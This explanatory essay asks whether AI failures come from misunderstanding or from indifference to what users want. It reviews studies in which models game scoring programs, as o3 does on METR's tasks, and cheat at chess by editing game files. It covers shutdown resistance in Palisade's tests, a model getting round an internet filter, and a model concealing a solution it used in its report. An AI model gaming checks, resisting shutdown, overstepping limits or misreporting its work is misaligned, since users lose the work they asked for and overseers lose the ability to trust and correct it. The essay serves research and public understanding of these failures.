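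Soares's main example is that chatbots have sometimes encouraged people who were losing touch with reality. If someone asks a chatbot in the abstract how to treat a user with symptoms of psychosis, it recommends telling him to get some sleep. In a long conversation with such a user, it may tell him that he is the chosen one. This resembles a failed information test, because the chatbot has the right information but doesn't act on it. The example is not conclusive, since the chatbot may fail to recognise symptoms that emerge slowly over many messages, and that would be a misunderstanding. Soares admits that the line between different kinds of failure is blurry here.

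In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Soares and Yudkowsky are dismissing the best evidence available. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so they have a stake in this debate. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training data never covered, and often give it new tools, yet hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone. They quote the online appendix to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, which says that a model's insistence on its own friendliness is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because its makers trained it until it said such things.

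Barnett and his co-authors reply that this reasoning would justify suspecting anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but it would be absurd to suspect a plot without some specific sign of one. The comparison works against people who think today's chatbots are secretly planning a massacre, but less well against Soares's theory, in which a chatbot needs no plan and only has to want something slightly different from what we want. A closer comparison would be a colleague whose bonus depends on bringing in cookies. We would have no reason to fear poison, but we couldn't infer much from the cookies about what he would do if the bonus stopped.

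The three also attack the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly, which they consider closer to how a person learns from an upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree. This is a good reason to expect an AI's motives to match its training more closely than human motives match what evolution selected for. But a system trained on people's ratings might still not learn to value honesty over approval, because training can instill either one, depending on which the ratings reward.

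Their title charges that no observation could ever count against the theory. Soares does offer a test, since he says the theories predict different behaviour in unusual cases. But anyone who accepts that test has to count both possible results, because counting only misbehaviour could make them more pessimistic but never less. Suppose the theory of strange drives gives a 90 percent chance of serious misbehaviour in some new setting, and the theory of caring systems gives 50 percent. Misbehaviour would then favour strange drives by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1, while good behaviour would favour caring systems by 50 to 10, or 5 to 1.

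Shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained that people who worry about AI often treat an alarming incident as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not treat the lack of more such incidents as a sign that it is easy. He finds it notable that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to situations somewhat unlike the training examples. He also argues that learning human concepts early makes a model more likely to end up with motives built from them.

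Chatbots' helpfulness is therefore some evidence that they give weight to what we meant. In conversations much like those in training, Soares is nearly right to discount it, because a system with no concern for people would behave almost as well as one with plenty. Good behaviour in new situations is better evidence, since a system whose motives only happened to match ours in training should go wrong more often elsewhere. But ordinary users never create the situation that worries Soares most, in which a system could get what it wants whether people like it or not. Their experience suggests that today's chatbots give intent enough weight to behave well under today's pressures, but it doesn't show how much stronger those pressures could get before the chatbots behaved badly.

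How closely a system's motives must match ours depends on its job. Carlsmith accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with enormous power could ruin the world. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse any chance to escape human control. Such a system could have odd motives and still be safe, as long as it behaves well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, much as a program that recognises cats can be useful without seeing them as people do. Even so, he thinks it would be "extremely dangerous" to rely on machines with strange drives that are smarter than people. He is more optimistic than Soares and Yudkowsky that it might work, but shares their alarm that anyone may have to try it.

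### How dependable the common sense is

Models have become much better at easy questions since GPT-4, though they still make odd mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four versions of the same task. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure counted a group only if the model answered all four versions correctly on each of four tries. On that measure, these five models averaged 85.8 percent of the groups, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

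Much of this fall is arithmetic. If a model were right 99 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 85 percent of the time (0.99¹⁶). The test is also harsher than everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly.

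Most of the models' mistakes had little to do with human wishes. About 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects that partly hid one another. Only 12 of the 544 questions tested whether a model could see the practical intent behind a statement instead of taking it literally, which is too few to support strong conclusions. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model overlooked what the question said and solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise. This is close to misunderstanding in the ordinary sense, because the model answers the question people would usually ask instead of the one it was given.

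Kelly and colleagues therefore give limited support to people who still say that AI doesn't understand what we mean. Such failures happen, and a system that takes thousands of actions a day has many chances to make one. But they are now exceptions in systems that usually understand well, whereas the boat's agent could not have understood at all. Even a perfect score wouldn't settle the claim about how much weight AI gives to what we meant, because the exam doesn't reward a model for ignoring what the questioner wants.

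### What has aged in the clips

The clips are outdated as evidence of what AI systems know. Language models have learned from text the common sense about racing that the boat's agent lacked, and much about almost everything else people do. A viewer would be wrong to expect a current assistant to circle in a lagoon because it doesn't know that races are meant to be finished. The broom is also outdated if people take it as a forecast that machines will follow everyday requests with stupid literalness.

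The clips are less dated as examples of how training can go wrong. When the host of Clearer Thinking brought up a program that steered a game boat in circles for points, Soares distinguished two problems. The first is choosing a target that would still be acceptable if a system pursued it to the extreme, which the boat's designers failed to do. The second is that a system may learn to pursue something slightly different from the target its designers chose. Soares considers the second problem more pressing with language models, which on the whole learn to be helpful but also pick up other drives.

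He then admitted that the two are hard to separate when the goal comes from ratings. Suppose people reward a chatbot with a thumbs up, and none of them is vulnerable to psychosis. Their ratings fit the goal of helping users and the goal of flattering them equally well. If the chatbot later flatters a vulnerable person, one could say either that its developers chose a bad measure or that it learned the wrong goal from a decent one.

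The hovering hand is much closer to this case than the boat is, because its reward also came from people's judgments, and developers have used the same basic method to train chatbots. Barnett and his co-authors think the fear of doom is unfounded, but they still count flattery and reward hacking among the most plausible risks from AI, because existing systems show both. Unlike the hand, though, a chatbot that praises a bad business plan can explain well why its user needed to hear the truth.

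## Models that can state the user's intent and still act against it

A chatbot that praises a bad business plan may simply have misjudged its user, since some people who ask for an honest opinion want encouragement. In programming tasks, the user more clearly wants a program that works, yet several recent models have put effort into writing programs that only appear to work. The agents in the clips found their exploits more or less by accident, but according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent language models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. When asked, some also admit that the user would not have wanted this.

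### METR's study of o3

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long train of thought before it answers or acts. In June 2025, METR described o3's behavior on software development and AI research tasks. METR had first tried the tasks on people and other AI systems to make sure the instructions were clear. In one task, o3 was supposed to write fast code. It wrote code that fetched the answer the scoring program had already computed, and it stopped that program from measuring the time properly. In other tasks, it changed the scoring so that any answer would pass.

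How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on a suite called HCAST, and in 30 percent or more on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function on RE-Bench may have made cheating easier and prompted o3 to try it. The comparison is rough because METR's staff investigated suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, while on HCAST they checked runs that another model had flagged as suspicious. METR thinks it may have missed a good deal of cheating.

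METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast-code task adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Ten answers is a small sample, but a model that answered "no" 75 percent of the time would have only about a 6 percent chance of giving ten in a row. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions did fit what the user wanted. So o3 seems to have cheated knowingly in some cases and misunderstood the user in others.

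METR also ran something close to an information test. It added different instructions to the prompt for a task on which o3 often cheated, ran o3 20 times with each, and checked whether its first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible effect", and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. METR adds that o3 probably recognised the story as contrived, so it might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

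People who did METR's tasks also had a reason to cheat, because they were paid more for better scores. METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. This suggests that the instructions were clear enough, at least to people, although people could also cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did.

### What else could explain the cheating

METR concludes that o3 understands what users want but seems "misaligned with the user's goals". That would be indifference, but two other explanations would produce similar evidence.

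One possible explanation is that o3 took the tasks for puzzles. METR raises this possibility, especially for cybersecurity tasks, where the model is supposed to break into things. A model that wrongly believes the user will enjoy an unconventional solution has misunderstood the user.

The other explanation is that the cheating is a habit from training that doesn't use the model's knowledge. A man who absent-mindedly drives to his office on a Sunday knows what day it is and would say so if asked, but he doesn't use that knowledge while driving. In the sum S + w × I, the second term is missing while the model acts. A habit is plausible here because o3 earned no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so whatever led it to cheat must have come from its training. METR also thinks its tests are probably more like the exercises that teach models to get high scores than those that teach them to follow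 instructions.

The ten answers don't rule out the possibility that o3 acted out of habit. It may have noticed the conflict between the plan and the user's intention only when METR's question mentioned both, as the driver would notice the mistake if a passenger asked where they were going.

| Explanation | Asked if the plan fits the intent | Told plainly not to cheat | Idea of intent while cheating |
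|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | says it does not | mostly carries on | correct, but outweighed |
| Puzzle | says it does | stops | wrong |
| Unthinking habit | says it does not, once asked | stops, if the reminder registers | absent |

METR's added instructions are therefore better evidence than the ten answers. Someone who thinks he is solving a puzzle should stop when he is told not to cheat, and the driver should turn round when his passenger mentions that it is Sunday. On METR's task, o3 mostly kept cheating. It may still have been acting from habit, but a habit that survives a clear reminder outweighs the user's intent, which counts as indifference.

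This reasoning assumes that o3 regarded its plan as cheating. It may not have, and might have defended this plan as it defended others. The most telling experiment would combine METR's two tests by telling the model not to cheat, waiting for it to cheat, and then asking whether the user would approve. METR reported the model's answers separately from the effect of the instructions.

METR got some evidence of what o3 was thinking as it worked. OpenAI normally hides o3's reasoning, but it agreed to run METR's cheating detector on the reasoning from 2,752 earlier queries. It then gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases and ten others picked at random. In the flagged cases, o3 had reasoned about its exploits in terse, often ungrammatical notes. This shows that o3 had thought about how to cheat, but a model can plan how to get round a scoring program without ever considering whether the user would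 mind.

### Eight settings and an explicit ban

METR focused on a single model and on technical work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested a range of models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. A sales agent short of its quota on the last day of the quarter could reach it by logging invalid sales. A data-entry agent given an empty file for one of its tasks could invent an answer. An email assistant could hide a message recommending that its user switch to a rival assistant. In two of the settings, a model had to write code to pass a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer.

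Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed some of their measurements to separate gaming from carelessness. In one, a customer-service agent had to give every customer, friendly or abusive, a link for rating its performance. A forgetful agent would omit the link about equally often for both groups, so they subtracted the omission rate for friendly customers from the rate for abusive ones. An agent that omitted the link for 30 percent of abusive customers and 10 percent of friendly ones would get a gaming rate of 20 percent.

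Every leading model tested gamed its specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the checking program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary.

The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had trained the second model from the first, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model always gamed more, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms, so a model that gamed in 10 percent of cases before this training would do so in 13 to 27 percent afterwards. The increase averaged 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase may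 reflect ability rather than inclination, because the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

The pattern suggests that this kind of training contributes to cheating, especially on tasks like those used in training. It fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that the grader's supposed preferences increasingly influenced the model during a training run for o3. But neither result shows whether the models learned to cheat specifically or learned a general style of reasoning that is good at finding loopholes.

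If models game their tasks on impulse and their better judgment would stop them, longer reasoning should make them do it less. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at both high and low reasoning settings gamed more at the high one, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. This is mild evidence against the impulse explanation. However, the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no written reasoning as with a great deal of it, which partly fits that explanation.

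Explicit instructions worked better here than in METR's study. When the researchers told models not to use the specific exploit available, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed to begin with. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding ones. In the data-entry setting, telling models they could skip an impossible task brought gaming below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which still gamed in 7 percent of cases.

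Much of the cheating on sales and data entry may therefore have been misunderstanding. An agent that believes it must hand in something for every file has misunderstood its job if it is allowed to leave a gap. But a model that stops only when someone names the exploit may be giving weight to instructions and very little to unstated wishes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that real users could not ban every exploit because they would not know them all. The coding results are closer to METR's, and for those, indifference or a stubborn habit looks more likely.

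The settings may also contain ambiguities that the researchers missed. In most settings, though, at least one model rarely cheated, which the researchers take as some evidence that a model could work out what it was supposed to do.

### Cheating at chess

In early 2025, Palisade Research told several models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than they were. The models could type commands into the computer running the game. Fortune (2025) reported that many of them cheated, either by asking Stockfish for moves or by overwriting the game's files, and that older models did so only when prompted. According to figures relayed by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, across hundreds of games OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat 37 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 11 percent of the time.

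In one losing position, o1-preview wrote in its notes that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the file that recorded where the pieces stood, and its opponent resigned. The model wrote the note before it cheated, so it had already thought of playing fairly, without anyone asking about it, and set the idea aside.

But the note also fits the puzzle explanation. The model seems to have concluded that whoever set the task did not require a fair game, which was not absurd. The instructions told it to take a look around and did not mention a tournament or a test of skill. A programmer who wanted to see how Stockfish handles a hopeless position might legitimately alter the same file. However, the rules of chess are well known, and some models with the same instructions left the files alone. Palisade's experiment shows that some models will look for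 a way around the rules when they can't win within them, but it can't establish whether they thought the user would object.

A later version gave the models an honest way to win. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026) rebuilt the chess game, added a large version of tic-tac-toe, and told the models to get the highest score they could. In tic-tac-toe, a win earned 10 points and a loss or draw subtracted 1. The model first lost a practice game, so it knew how strong its opponent was. In the real game, it could give up some points for a hint that revealed the best move.

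Suppose one hint is enough to win and deducts c points from the score. In the model S + w × I, winning honestly is then worth 10 − c + w, and winning by cheating is worth 10. The system cheats when c is greater than w, so the deduction at which it starts cheating measures the weight it gives to playing fairly. A system that thought cheating was perfectly welcome would never take a hint, because losing even one point would leave it worse off.

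OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro bought hints when they had to give up only a few points. As hints required more points, the models cheated more, roughly linearly. They almost never bought a hint for 11 points, when even winning with it would have been no better than losing. In both games, GPT-5 was the most willing to give up points for hints and Gemini 3 Pro the least. Some less capable models took hints even when they gained nothing by it, so their choices are weak evidence of what they valued.

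The result favours a milder kind of indifference, in which a model has some reason not to cheat but a few points can outweigh it. That reason may not be respect for the user's wishes. Cheating takes effort and might fail, and the prompt mentioned hints but not cheating, so a hint could have seemed the natural thing to try. Kroiz and Singh don't claim to have proved anything about what the models were thinking.

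One of Kroiz and Singh's findings fits a habit better than a calculation. In some games, o3 tried early on to read its opponent's code, which always failed because the researchers had made the code unreadable. Kroiz and Singh replayed four games many times from just before and just after individual steps. They found that the failed attempt itself made o3 more likely to cheat later, although o3 had learned nothing useful from it. If o3 had been comparing the value of a hint with the value of cheating, the failed attempt should not have made cheating more likely. Once o3 had started looking for a way round the game, it seems to have been more likely to keep going. GPT-5 did not show this effect.

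### Refusing to be switched off

Palisade's other experiment, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), is better known and at first sight more alarming. Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message announced that the computer would shut down before they could finish. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

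Critics objected that the models had received two conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. Palisade responded by testing clearer wording. Its most emphatic version put allowing the shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47 percent of tests when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished.

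Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, built a similar experiment with five versions and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Version | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
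| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The 7 percent is less bad than it looks, because Gemini also failed the test if it tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, which a conscientious worker might do. With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each, even when warned that they would be wiped and replaced. A model that resisted in one run in 200 would very likely have done so at least once in 500 runs.

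Gemini's written reasoning supports the puzzle explanation more directly. Even after the advance instruction, it did not comply immediately in 16 percent of runs, and in 89 percent of those its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions had caused the resistance and that the experiment was poor evidence of a drive to survive. They did not claim that their wording would work in every situation.

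They also tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own version of the test and found them less effective than their own prompt. One difference is that they had told the model to keep asking for the next problem. They had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown, so a model could fail the test while trying to obey. That explains some of Gemini's failures, but not why codex-mini actively prevented a shutdown it had been told to allow.

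The case for misunderstanding is strong for Gemini because its reasoning shows the confusion and its behaviour changed when clearer instructions resolved it. The case is weaker for o3 because telling a model that shutdown takes priority also suggests what a grader would reward. A model aiming only for a high grade would obey that instruction as readily as one that had been confused.

A commenter on Palisade's post made much the same point with an experiment. The commenter thought reasoning models behave as though a hidden grader will mark their work, and after some trial and error wrote a prompt that described the exercise as a points system, in which a model earned points for the shutdown once it had been announced. With this prompt, warning a model that it would never run again did not noticeably increase its resistance to shutdown, although a similar warning had increased resistance in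 every model in Palisade's own tests. The commenter took this as evidence of an instinct to complete tasks rather than to survive. Palisade's researchers also doubted that a survival drive was a good explanation.

Palisade's experiment also shows that a model's account of its own motives may be unreliable. Several models said they had ignored the shutdown instruction because it came from the user, and developer instructions outrank user instructions. But when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction into the developer's message, the models resisted more often. Other models falsely reported that they had received orders to override the shutdown.

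These inventions do not discredit o3's answers to METR in the same way. METR asked whether a plan fitted the user's intention, and a model can judge that by comparing the plan with the request, even if it doesn't know why it made the plan. o3's answers are therefore fair evidence that it has a correct idea of the user's intent, but weak evidence about whether that idea was active when it cheated.

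### Looking inside the model

Researchers can look for that idea in a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it writes. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), researchers train one version of a model on examples of cheating and another on ordinary instructions, and record the activations of both. A second program reduces the activations to a small number of active features. A classifier then uses these features to estimate, while the model is still writing, how likely the response is to be a cheat.

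Such a detector might catch cheating that a model's text conceals. But it learns whatever distinguishes the two versions, which could be a way of working that doesn't involve considering the user. To tell indifference from unthinking habit, researchers need to find evidence that the model represents the user's wishes, as well as signs of cheating.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June with the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, comes closer to this. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions, and looked for places where the descriptions disagreed with the model's stated reasoning. In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to use the internet directly. A filter blocked its first attempt, and the model then got round the filter. Its written reasoning presented this as a check on whether the network was working, but the tool's description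 was of a deliberate attempt to get past the filter.

In another case, the records of a programming project contained a finished solution to the task, and nothing forbade Mythos 5 to look at it. The model used the solution, justified its choices as ordinary good engineering, and did not mention the solution in its final report. According to the tool, the model was reasoning as it gave this justification that it had to look like good practice and not like "matching the grader". It is debatable whether using the solution went against anyone's intent, but if the tool's description is right, the model was misrepresenting its work.

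Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some actions, that they are off-limits. Unlike o3's answers to METR, this evidence comes from the moment of acting. If it holds up, it counts against both the puzzle and the unthinking habit, at least in the internet case, where the model had a clear rule.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Anthropic warns that its tool can produce false descriptions, and that a description shows only which concepts the model associates with its situation, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them. A model might associate a trick with rule-breaking just because the two often appear together in text. Anthropic also chose these cases from transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

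In behavioural tests, newer models still cheat on some impossible tasks, though less often when told not to. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 computer tasks that it had made impossible, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. The model should have reported the problem, but it sometimes wrote the missing email itself and sent it. It used such workarounds more often than two recent Claude models did, though instructions discouraging them still helped. The online summary *Reward Hacking* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 percent when told not to. Both rates were the lowest of any model in the comparison.

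An instruction removed a little under half of Mythos Preview's cheating. The model could have misunderstood what users wanted in those cases, or it could have been willing to obey explicit orders without much regard for unspoken wishes. The rest of its cheating continued despite a plain request, as most of o3's did, and is harder to explain as misunderstanding. Later in 2026, Anthropic wrote in a post about cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance.

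A more decisive experiment would change how a model internally represents the user's intent and test whether its behavior changes. Researchers can already strengthen or suppress some of a model's internal concepts while it works, a technique called steering. Anthropic steered Mythos 5's awareness of being graded and found that this changed how the model communicated during coding tasks. Researchers might be able to do the same with a model's recognition that the user doesn't want what it is doing. If strengthening that recognition a little stopped the cheating, the recognition had probably been missing or faint. If the recognition was already strong and the model kept cheating, indifference would be the best description.

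## How to show the clips without misleading people

People who show the boat clip to the public usually want viewers to think about far more capable machines. One animated video on specification gaming reaches that subject in a few minutes. The YouTube channel Rational Animations made it as a sequel to its film about the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky's mindless wish-granting device. Robert Miles, who also makes his own AI safety videos, narrates it.

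### From a Lego brick to catastrophe

Miles asks viewers to think of learning agents as "less powerful outcome pumps, or little genies". Unlike the pump, which has no mind, a genie in a story often knows exactly what its master meant. He then explains why goals are hard to write down. An exam should measure what students understand, but they can pass by cheating or cramming. The channel could pay a bot farm to watch the video, which would raise the view count without teaching anyone anything.

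Next he shows the arm flipping its brick and the hand hovering in front of the ball, then moves quickly to examples with higher stakes. He mentions medicine and the stock market, then asks about systems "at least as capable and generally intelligent as humans" that are free to act on the internet. He warns that if the core objective of such a system were even slightly wrong, the result could be deadly for individuals or for all of civilisation.

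This last jump needs a premise that the narration leaves out. The arm had no idea what anyone wanted. A system as intelligent as a person would understand its designers, but it might follow the faulty objective anyway. People who already know the argument will read this premise into the phrase "core objective", but a newcomer probably won't. One writer on AI risk complains of meeting many people who think such failures are a "skill issue" that a smarter AI would get over.

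The video's example of students who cheat in exams could fill this gap, because those students generally know what exams are for. Miles uses the example only to show that exam results are an imperfect measure, but he could have returned to it after the clip of the hand and said that a human-level AI might be more like the cheating student than like the hand.

### Knowing and not "caring"

Nicky Case's *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* (2024), an illustrated introduction for general readers, explicitly states the missing premise that an advanced AI will know what we want and not "care". Case compares this to a chief executive who knows that pollution hurts people and pollutes anyway, and to a program that stores our wishes but does not use them to rank its options.

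The chief executive is an easy example to grasp because everybody has heard of someone like him. He doesn't hate the people downstream, and explaining their suffering to him at greater length wouldn't make him clean up the river. But because he is human, a reader may imagine that an AI would also be greedy, or that it would have a conscience someone could appeal to.

The program has no such baggage. Suppose it keeps this list of plans:

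| Plan | Profit | People who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 5% |
| B | 100 | 90% |
| C | 80 | 95% |

If the program sorts the list by profit, it picks plan A. Making the approval figures more accurate, or deleting them, would not change its choice. This example illustrates the model S + w × I with w = 0, without algebra. It shows that something with no feelings can have accurate information about what people want and not act on it. The example leaves open how often training would produce such a program, which is what Carlsmith and Soares disagree about.

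Melanie Mitchell is suspicious of a similar comparison with business. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, she recalls an article in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asked what sort of entity pursues a single goal even if that uses up all the world's resources. His answer was a big corporation. Mitchell thinks people have modelled their fantasies about AI on corporations. The idea may have come from there and still be true. If corporations do behave like this, they are examples of capable systems that know what people want and override it, although their makers are people and their history is nothing like a neural network's.

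### Three captions for the boat

Suppose a film-maker has the CoastRunners footage and room for a line or two of text. She could write any of these:

- **Misunderstanding:** "This AI misunderstood the game: it thought the aim was to collect points."
- **Malice:** "Told to win a race, this AI set out to defy its makers."
- **Accurate:** "Training rewarded this program for points, not for finishing the race. Circling earned more points, and nothing told the program that its designers wanted a race."

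The footage is the same each time, but the captions lead viewers to expect different things of a smarter system.

| Caption | What a smarter system would do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | realise that it should race | more intelligence or a clearer explanation |
| Malice | rebel more cleverly | switching off any machine that seems hostile |
| Accurate | unclear | a score that rewards racing |

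A caption saying that the program misunderstood the game is reassuring, because it suggests the danger will pass as machines improve. It is also false, because the program had no beliefs about the aim of the game.

The caption about malice is false, because nobody told the boat to win a race and it never gave up points to thwart anyone. The caption is also frightening, and it leads viewers to watch for hostility, which is the wrong sign. They may then feel safe with any chatbot that is polite and eager to help.

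The accurate caption has 26 words, twice as many as either of the others, and it leaves viewers with a question that many will answer by assuming a smarter program would know what was intended and do it. In a film about superintelligence, the narrator therefore needs to add something like "A smarter program would probably know what its designers wanted, but it would race only if it gave their wishes enough weight."

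*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, gives a good reason to distinguish failures that look alike on screen. It compares a military drone that can't aim with one that shoots anybody wearing a hat. The drone that can't aim is much safer, because it hits people only by chance. Someone who mistakes the second drone for a bad shot will greatly underestimate it, and may even try to improve its aim.

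### "Cheating" and "hacking"

Some people worry about the opposite error, in which viewers read too much into a machine. Palisade Research wrote in its fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that some leading models "sometimes cheat at chess by hacking their environment". A critic of the appeal objected that people outside programming understand hacking as something bad, in which an intruder gets past security into a place where he isn't wanted and gains an unfair advantage. The chess experiment had no security to get past, and its instructions encouraged the model to look around.

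As a comparison, the critic described a homeowner who waves his arm at some fallen branches and asks his landscapers to clear up the mess. If they also knock down a spotless white gazebo, he has reason to wonder about them. But if they also clear away his modern art project, which is made of sticks, has no label and stands next to the branches, he has learned only that he gives bad instructions.

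Another participant replied that nobody had held the boat to this standard. People said it gamed its specification, and no one took this to mean it was malicious. That is a fair defence of the term "specification gaming", but the boat still fits the critic's comparison very well. Its score was such a poor guide to racing that we can learn a lot about the score from the circling, and almost nothing about the boat's character. "Cheating" would be the wrong word for it, even though the failure was real and worth studying.

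A third participant offered to bet that most people would call the chess result cheating if they heard the experiment described without that word. They might well, but this would show that Palisade was using the word in its ordinary sense, not that the model thought it was breaking a rule.

A Palisade researcher who joined the discussion wanted to correct two public misconceptions, that AI systems can't really reason and that they are more like people than they are. In particular, the researcher thought people often wrongly credit models with long-term drives. Yet in an appeal, Palisade Research lists among its successes that Representative Scott Perry cited its findings in a House hearing. He said that AI had "chosen on occasion to further its goals", and a listener could easily picture a machine with plans of its own. Palisade is more careful elsewhere in the appeal, where it says that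 research on models' behaviour mostly produces "existence proofs", meaning demonstrations that a model can do something under certain conditions.

Quanta Magazine's essay criticizes frightening AI stories more broadly. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human worker through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. According to the essay, Harari left out that researchers had told the model to hire somebody on TaskRabbit, given it a false name and a credit card, and reminded it of its task when it lost track. OpenAI's published account had also left out these prompts.

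The complaint about missing prompts is strong, and it applies to the clips. The boat's reward function played the role of a prompt, and a clip that omits it makes the circling look like the machine's own idea.

The essay's larger conclusion is harder to accept. Its author thinks we fear desire in machines more than intelligence, and finds no evidence that today's systems have goals or desires of their own. In the essay, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that it constantly had to maintain. He may be right about caring in that sense, but a chess program protects its king without a body or feelings, and the risk argument depends only on behaviour of this kind. By the essay's own account, nobody told GPT-4 to say it had poor eyesight. The author explains the lie as a statistically likely thing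 for the person GPT-4 was playing to say, but the worker still believed it. Mitchell, who shares the author's doubts about machine desires, warns that systems with access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

It is sensible to use "cheat" only when there is evidence that the system had the rule and broke it. The word fits o3 in METR's tests, where it usually went on planning to exploit the scoring after being told not to cheat. It doesn't fit the boat or the hand that supposedly fooled its judges. Writers about AI seem to use "fool" readily. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) measured how human-like research abstracts and news headlines make technology sound. They found "fool" among the verbs most typical of human-like descriptions in the abstracts, and they found more human-like language in the headlines than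 in the abstracts.

### What audiences take from what they see

Changing the wording may matter less than both sides of this argument assume. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 people in the United States for their views on AI before and after they read several pages about it. Of the 815, 718 read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the versions used human-like language, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The others referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

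The researchers compared how much the two groups changed their minds on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether people could lose control of AI. On 12 of them, the evidence favoured little or no difference, and on the other it was inconclusive. The remaining 97 people, who read articles warning of catastrophe, became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. So a single reading session could change opinions, but human-like wording had little immediate effect.

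This is somewhat reassuring for people who use the word "cheat" too freely. But Hou and colleagues varied the wording of fairly dry explanations, while the captions for the boat clip make different claims about what happened. The researchers also didn't ask whether readers thought an AI knew what people wanted, and they point out that small effects could add up as people read headlines over many years.

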